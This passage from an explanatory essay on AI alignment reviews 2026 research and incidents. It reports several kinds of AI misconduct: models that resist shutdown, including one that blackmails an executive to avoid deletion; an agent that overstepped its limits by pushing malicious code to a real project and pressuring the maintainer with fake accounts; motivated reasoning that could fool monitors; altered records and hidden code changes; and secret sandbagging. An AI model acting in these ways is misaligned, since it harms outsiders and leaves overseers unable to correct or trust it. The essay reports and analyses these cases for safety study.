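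The researchers don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Teaching the grid agent honesty might make blackmail unlikely, but its score would still reward a falsified log, so the developers would need to fix the score too.

### A virtuous model and a subordinate one

If reasons carry over to new situations, it matters which reasons a model learns. *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk* (Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn, 2026) compares three short constitutions. The virtuous one draws on Aristotle's ethics and instructs the AI to pursue excellence through its own judgement. The subordinate one draws on Aristotle's account of the "natural slave" in the *Politics* and instructs the AI to accept its goals from people. The generic one calls for helpful, honest and harmless answers.

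The researchers began with a version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, that complied with nearly any request. For each harmful request, another model used one constitution to criticise and rewrite the answer. They then trained the small model on the rewritten answers, mixed with examples of ordinary helpfulness. They repeated their main comparisons with two larger models, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral Large.

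To measure what they call existential risk, they asked whether each model would endorse 779 statements about matters such as power, self-improvement and human oversight. This table gives the percentage of answers that counted as risky after training that included some questions of this kind:

| Subject of the statements | Virtuous | Subordinate | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from human oversight | 65.0 | 1.7 | 18.3 |
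| Freedom from human monitoring | 68.3 | 11.7 | 46.7 |
| Acquiring power | 28.3 | 10.0 | 21.7 |
| Becoming more creative | 71.7 | 23.3 | 85.0 |
| All thirteen subjects | 53.5 | 15.4 | 37.1 |

The overall figures make the virtuous model sound more alarming than it was, because they give a wish to be more creative as much weight as a wish to escape oversight. The generic model was keener on creativity than the virtuous one. The large gap between those two models was over oversight, and that is a serious difference, since people need to be able to correct an agent whose goals may be flawed. (All three constitutions improved on the original model, which gave risky answers 64.7 per cent of the time.)

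The models might not act on the views they endorsed, so the researchers also tested how they behaved. In one set of scenarios, a user pressed an AI to give up some of its authority or access. In another, the AI read in its inbox that its employer planned to replace or restrict it. The virtuous models resisted significantly more than the subordinate ones.

The safety ranking reversed when people tried to misuse the models. On HarmBench, the collection of harmful requests that Howe and Carroll also used, the subordinate models were the least safe. They also did worse than the virtuous models when an employer ordered something that its own expert had called unlawful or unsafe, such as shipping contaminated food. A subordinate grid agent might therefore let its engineers switch it off but also let a corrupt manager black out a village.

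Models picked up these attitudes even from indirect training. When asked how to steal a wallet, both the virtuous and the subordinate AI refused, but the virtuous AI appealed to its own integrity and the subordinate AI to its role in serving humanity. After training only on answers of this general sort, the virtuous model gave risky answers on statements about independence from oversight 50.0 per cent of the time, compared with 3.3 per cent for the subordinate model.

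To study this spread more directly, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Mistral 7B in a companion study, *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*. They used the virtuous and subordinate constitutions, one that judges acts by their consequences, and one that follows Kant's ethics of duty. They trained some copies on a broad range of harmful requests and others only on harassment or only on illegal acts. The narrow training also made models safer in areas the researchers had removed from the training data, which is the reverse of the emergent misalignment that can follow from reward hacking.

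Among the broadly trained models, the virtuous one was safest overall and the subordinate one least safe. But when training covered only harassment, the consequence-based model was safest. The models also came to endorse much of the wider outlook behind their constitutions, and the virtuous ones were the least willing to defer to authority. So good values can spread beyond the cases used to teach them, but unwanted attitudes may develop too.

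### Whether the virtuous constitution tests virtue

The virtuous constitution's account of virtue is unusually self-regarding. It makes the AI's own excellence its ultimate good and says that helping people is commendable "insofar as it is conducive to exercising those virtues". It says little about generosity or gentleness, both of which Aristotle discusses. It tells the AI to judge every instruction, to resist being shaped by approval, and to refuse to will its own shutdown out of humiliation, though it allows for a "reasoned termination". A model that learns this text and then objects to oversight is therefore following it fairly closely.

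Del Pinal and colleagues checked that the text was recognisably Aristotelian by having two language models rate how well it reflected Aristotle's virtue ethics. The models read it without its title or preamble and gave it about 8 out of 10. The text is therefore a reasonable version of one tradition, but a text faithful to Aristotle can still leave out virtues that matter more for an AI, such as humility about judgements that nobody else can check.

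The researchers reply that an account of flourishing could avoid the problem only by playing down the agent's self-confidence, its pursuit of excellence, and its right to demand reasons when others interfere. They think such an account would be close to the subordinate constitution. But people often defer without being servile. A surgeon can be proud of her skill and still stop when a colleague tells her to, because she knows that confident surgeons are sometimes wrong, and she can argue about it afterwards.

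Del Pinal and colleagues' generic constitution gives some support to this middle position. It prescribes practical moral wisdom and the voice of a "wise, peaceful, and ethically admirable person", yet the model trained on it showed much less support for independence from oversight. They also note that Anthropic's constitution aims for a good, wise and virtuous agent, and in Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, training on documents about that constitution made blackmail less common. The comparison is loose because the models and tests were different, but it suggests that the emphasis on autonomy, rather than virtue in general, may have caused the problem.

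Some of the virtuous model's worst conduct also violated its constitution. In one printed example, a version based on Qwen3.5-35B tried to prevent its own deletion by threatening to expose an executive's affair. The constitution forbids exploiting people's vulnerabilities, although the prompt had told the model to put business results ahead of ethics. In another example, the same model followed an order to release a drug and withheld a warning that about 3 per cent of patients might react badly. It reasoned that "my role is to execute the plan", a kind of obedience its constitution rejects. These are only two responses, but they show that the model had learned to endorse its constitution without reliably following it.

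A fairer test of virtue would keep honesty, justice and good judgement in the constitution and change only the part about autonomy. Researchers could instruct the AI in one version to resist interference it considers unjustified, and in another to object openly and then accept the decision, while still refusing to take part in serious harm. If the second version reduced both misuse and resistance to oversight, the trade-off would come largely from the wording of these constitutions. If it didn't, developers would have to decide how much of one danger to accept to reduce the other.

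## What AI agents have done in use and in safety tests

In most experiments on language models, the people at risk are fictional. But in 2026, AI developers and a British government institute reported cases in which agents acted without permission against real people, companies and websites. In the most serious case, investigators replayed the events with some facts changed.

### An attack on a real software project

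The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced AI models for the British government. In July 2026 it was running a hacking exercise in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that the testers provided internet access so the agents could download tools. The testers also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full abilities. They ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in ten runs an agent took action against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the exercise.

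Nine of those runs involved Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. In the worst one, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project. It then created several fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes the project accepts. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

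Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI concluded that it did so to complete its task. The behavior was partly due to how the exercise was set up. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that the task had no permitted solution, and the testers hadn't told it to leave outsiders alone. But the agent also behaved this way in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

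The assigned goal was harmless because the data existed only for the exercise. If Mythos 5 had a flawed goal, it came from training and may have been a tendency to finish whatever task it has, even if that means doing almost any harm to other people.

### Telling the agent that its target is real

Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as though they were characters in the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this for AISI by replaying the incident offline (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

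An agent on a long task may write a summary of its work to use when the full record grows too long. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly described the maintainer as simulated. They added up to 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that the internet was real. In some replays they let the agent continue while another program generated the responses to its actions. In others they stopped the agent and asked it about the maintainer.

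With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and go beyond its task. With all 16, it continued the attack in every one of 25 replays. (The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing, so not every replay reached the point of harm.)

Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section telling the agent explicitly not to attack, and it continued in only 3 of 25 replays. They find those three worrying, but the order usually stopped the agent when facts about who would suffer had not. Mythos 5 seems to have given some weight to limits that people set and very little to the harm itself. An agent like that can be expected to avoid only the harms that somebody has thought to forbid. However, the order may also just have been harder to overlook than the facts.

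Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would harm a real person. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three models, including Mythos 5. A question that mentions harm may prompt a more cautious answer.

### Why it went ahead

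Aristotle's weak-willed guest judges that he should not eat the cake even as he eats it. Mythos 5 looks similar, since it called the attack harmful and carried on. But in the replays where models attacked, their written reasoning mentioned harm to real people or systems in only 11 to 57 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In the rest, there is no sign that the model judged against attacking. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may carry over well to direct questions but less well to long, difficult tasks. If so, Mythos 5's habits in answering questions about harm had little influence on its habits in carrying out tasks.

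The agent may also have believed that it was in a test and that nobody could get hurt. Hacking exercises do sometimes include invented people, so the idea wasn't absurd. But the clarifications changed what Mythos 5 said about the maintainer without changing what it did, which is hard to explain if a mistaken belief was the only cause. The agent might have kept the belief while it was working and dropped it only when someone asked about it, but we would still need to know why it kept the belief until then.

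The agent's arguments that the maintainer was fake were poor. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 treated a mention of AI coding tools in the maintainer's profile as evidence of a fake in 83 per cent of its answers, though many real programmers use such tools. In about a third, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of it, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. In 12 per cent, it found the date, 2026, suspicious, though the date was correct.

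Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that would let the agent continue. They interpret this as motivated reasoning, which Howe and Carroll also found in a much smaller model. The count alone is weaker evidence than it seems, because it partly measures how often each model was wrong. The maintainer was real, so a model that gave the right answer needed fewer bad arguments. A better sign of motivated reasoning is that Mythos 5 became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as it continued the task, although the evidence didn't support that.

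A trained drive to finish tasks would explain most of these findings. It would give the agent a reason to prefer the conclusion that nobody was at risk. It would also explain why an order worked better than information, because an order changes what counts as doing the task properly, while a fact about the maintainer doesn't. Reward-seeking, the pursuit of a grader's approval, could produce the same behaviour. The drive is compatible with the mistaken belief, since an agent motivated to finish the task could use the belief as an excuse. This seems the most likely explanation, but the evidence is indirect, because Järviniemi and colleagues didn't have the details of Mythos 5's training and relied heavily on what the model wrote about itself.

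Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than less capable models from the same company, so greater skill at reasoning had not solved the problem. Such arguments can also mislead people monitoring for misconduct. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that one of its monitoring programs would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified.

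### Whether newer models behave better

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises. Each began with a record of failed attempts, so that the agent would be short of permitted options. They counted how often an agent tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and looked at why agents stopped when they didn't get that far:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping in other runs |
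|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it ran into obstacles or expected to. Its record resembles that of a grid agent that leaves the fault log alone because it can't edit the log. OpenAI's later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attempted attacks. Opus 4.8's low figure may also make it look safer than it is, because it usually reached the limit on how much text it could handle before the exercise ended.

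Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, with the rate of misbehaviour falling from 60 per cent to almost nothing. However, the newer models were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to training.

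In 89 per cent of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly said that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might behave better when it thinks the consequences are real. But Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model treated 0.76 per cent of real internal tasks as simulations. An agent that behaves well only when it believes people could get hurt would be unsafe on some of those tasks. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers count bad behaviour as evidence of a problem even when the model says it is in a simulation.

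AISI doesn't intend to rely on the models' judgement in future tests. In July the main protection was a maintainer who was alert, but UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

### How often agents exceed their limits

Anthropic found four similar incidents in its own records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that a mistake by an outside company had connected the models to the open internet during hacking exercises. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public site, and Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. These models had been told in their instructions that they were in a simulation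 with no internet access, so they had much better reason than Mythos 5 had in AISI's exercise to think nobody could get hurt.

Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious as these four. Most of the transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack a real outsider, so the search doesn't show how often an agent would do so in ordinary work. The result also depends on how thorough the search was, since Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. In AISI's exercise, Mythos 5 did have the opportunity, and it exceeded its limits in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent. That rate doesn't show how often an agent would do so in ordinary work either, because it comes from one hard exercise with the usual safeguards off.

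Monitoring of ordinary work gives a more useful rate, though only for misconduct that the monitor detects. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports that the model got round a restriction in fewer than one in 10,000 of its outputs. At one in 10,000, a million outputs would contain about 100 cases. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic called it the best-aligned the company had released, but added that its skill with software made it better at working around restrictions. A model can therefore try to exceed its limits less often than earlier models and still do more damage when it tries.

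OpenAI had similar trouble with a model trained to work on long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that persistence helps such a model solve hard problems but also gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. For example, an agent with a one in 1,000 chance of exceeding its limits at each step would have about a 1 per cent chance of doing so in a ten-step task and about a 63 per cent chance in a thousand-step task. OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed some failures that appeared during internal use. The company paused access to the model, then restored it with new safeguards.

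The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI's agents had mostly left their restricted environments to deliver finished work, so people soon found out. He points out that an agent that left for another reason might not reveal that it had left. Published incidents may therefore give a misleading picture of agents' motives, because people most easily discover the cases in which the agent wasn't trying to hide.

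Järviniemi and colleagues cite incidents involving models from three other developers, OpenAI, Meta and Google. In one, a Google model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems. By September 2026 OpenAI had published nine reports on misaligned behaviour and notices about three incidents. Models from more than one company have therefore attacked real targets, though these cases may not all have the same cause.

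### Poor work without an objection

All these agents went too far to finish their tasks, but an agent may also work against its task. Anthropic has published simulated case studies in which models acted against a user's instructions because of a motive of their own, such as protecting another model. The misconduct in these studies included altering records and hiding a change to code.

An agent could even work against a task for a decent reason. For example, it might have reasonable moral doubts about the work and do it badly on purpose without telling anyone.

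That would be craftiness in Aquinas's sense, even if the motive were good. When a model refuses a task, its users can argue with it, change the task or give the work to someone else, but a model that secretly does the work badly denies them that choice and may lead them to draw false conclusions from the results. Values that limit which tasks a model will do are therefore not enough to make it safe if it doesn't also value being open about those limits.

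Deliberately poor work could also be hard to notice. If an agent normally completed half its tasks but only 40 per cent of those it had doubts about, a researcher would need roughly 390 tasks of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gap. Someone who set a single task and saw the agent fail would probably conclude that the task was difficult.

Suppose the engineers ask the grid agent to look for weaknesses in the program that checks its fault log. The agent decides that helping people get past a safety check would be wrong, so it reports two trivial faults and leaves out a serious one. If it had refused, the engineers would have asked someone else. Instead, they conclude the checker is sound and rely on it during the next storm.
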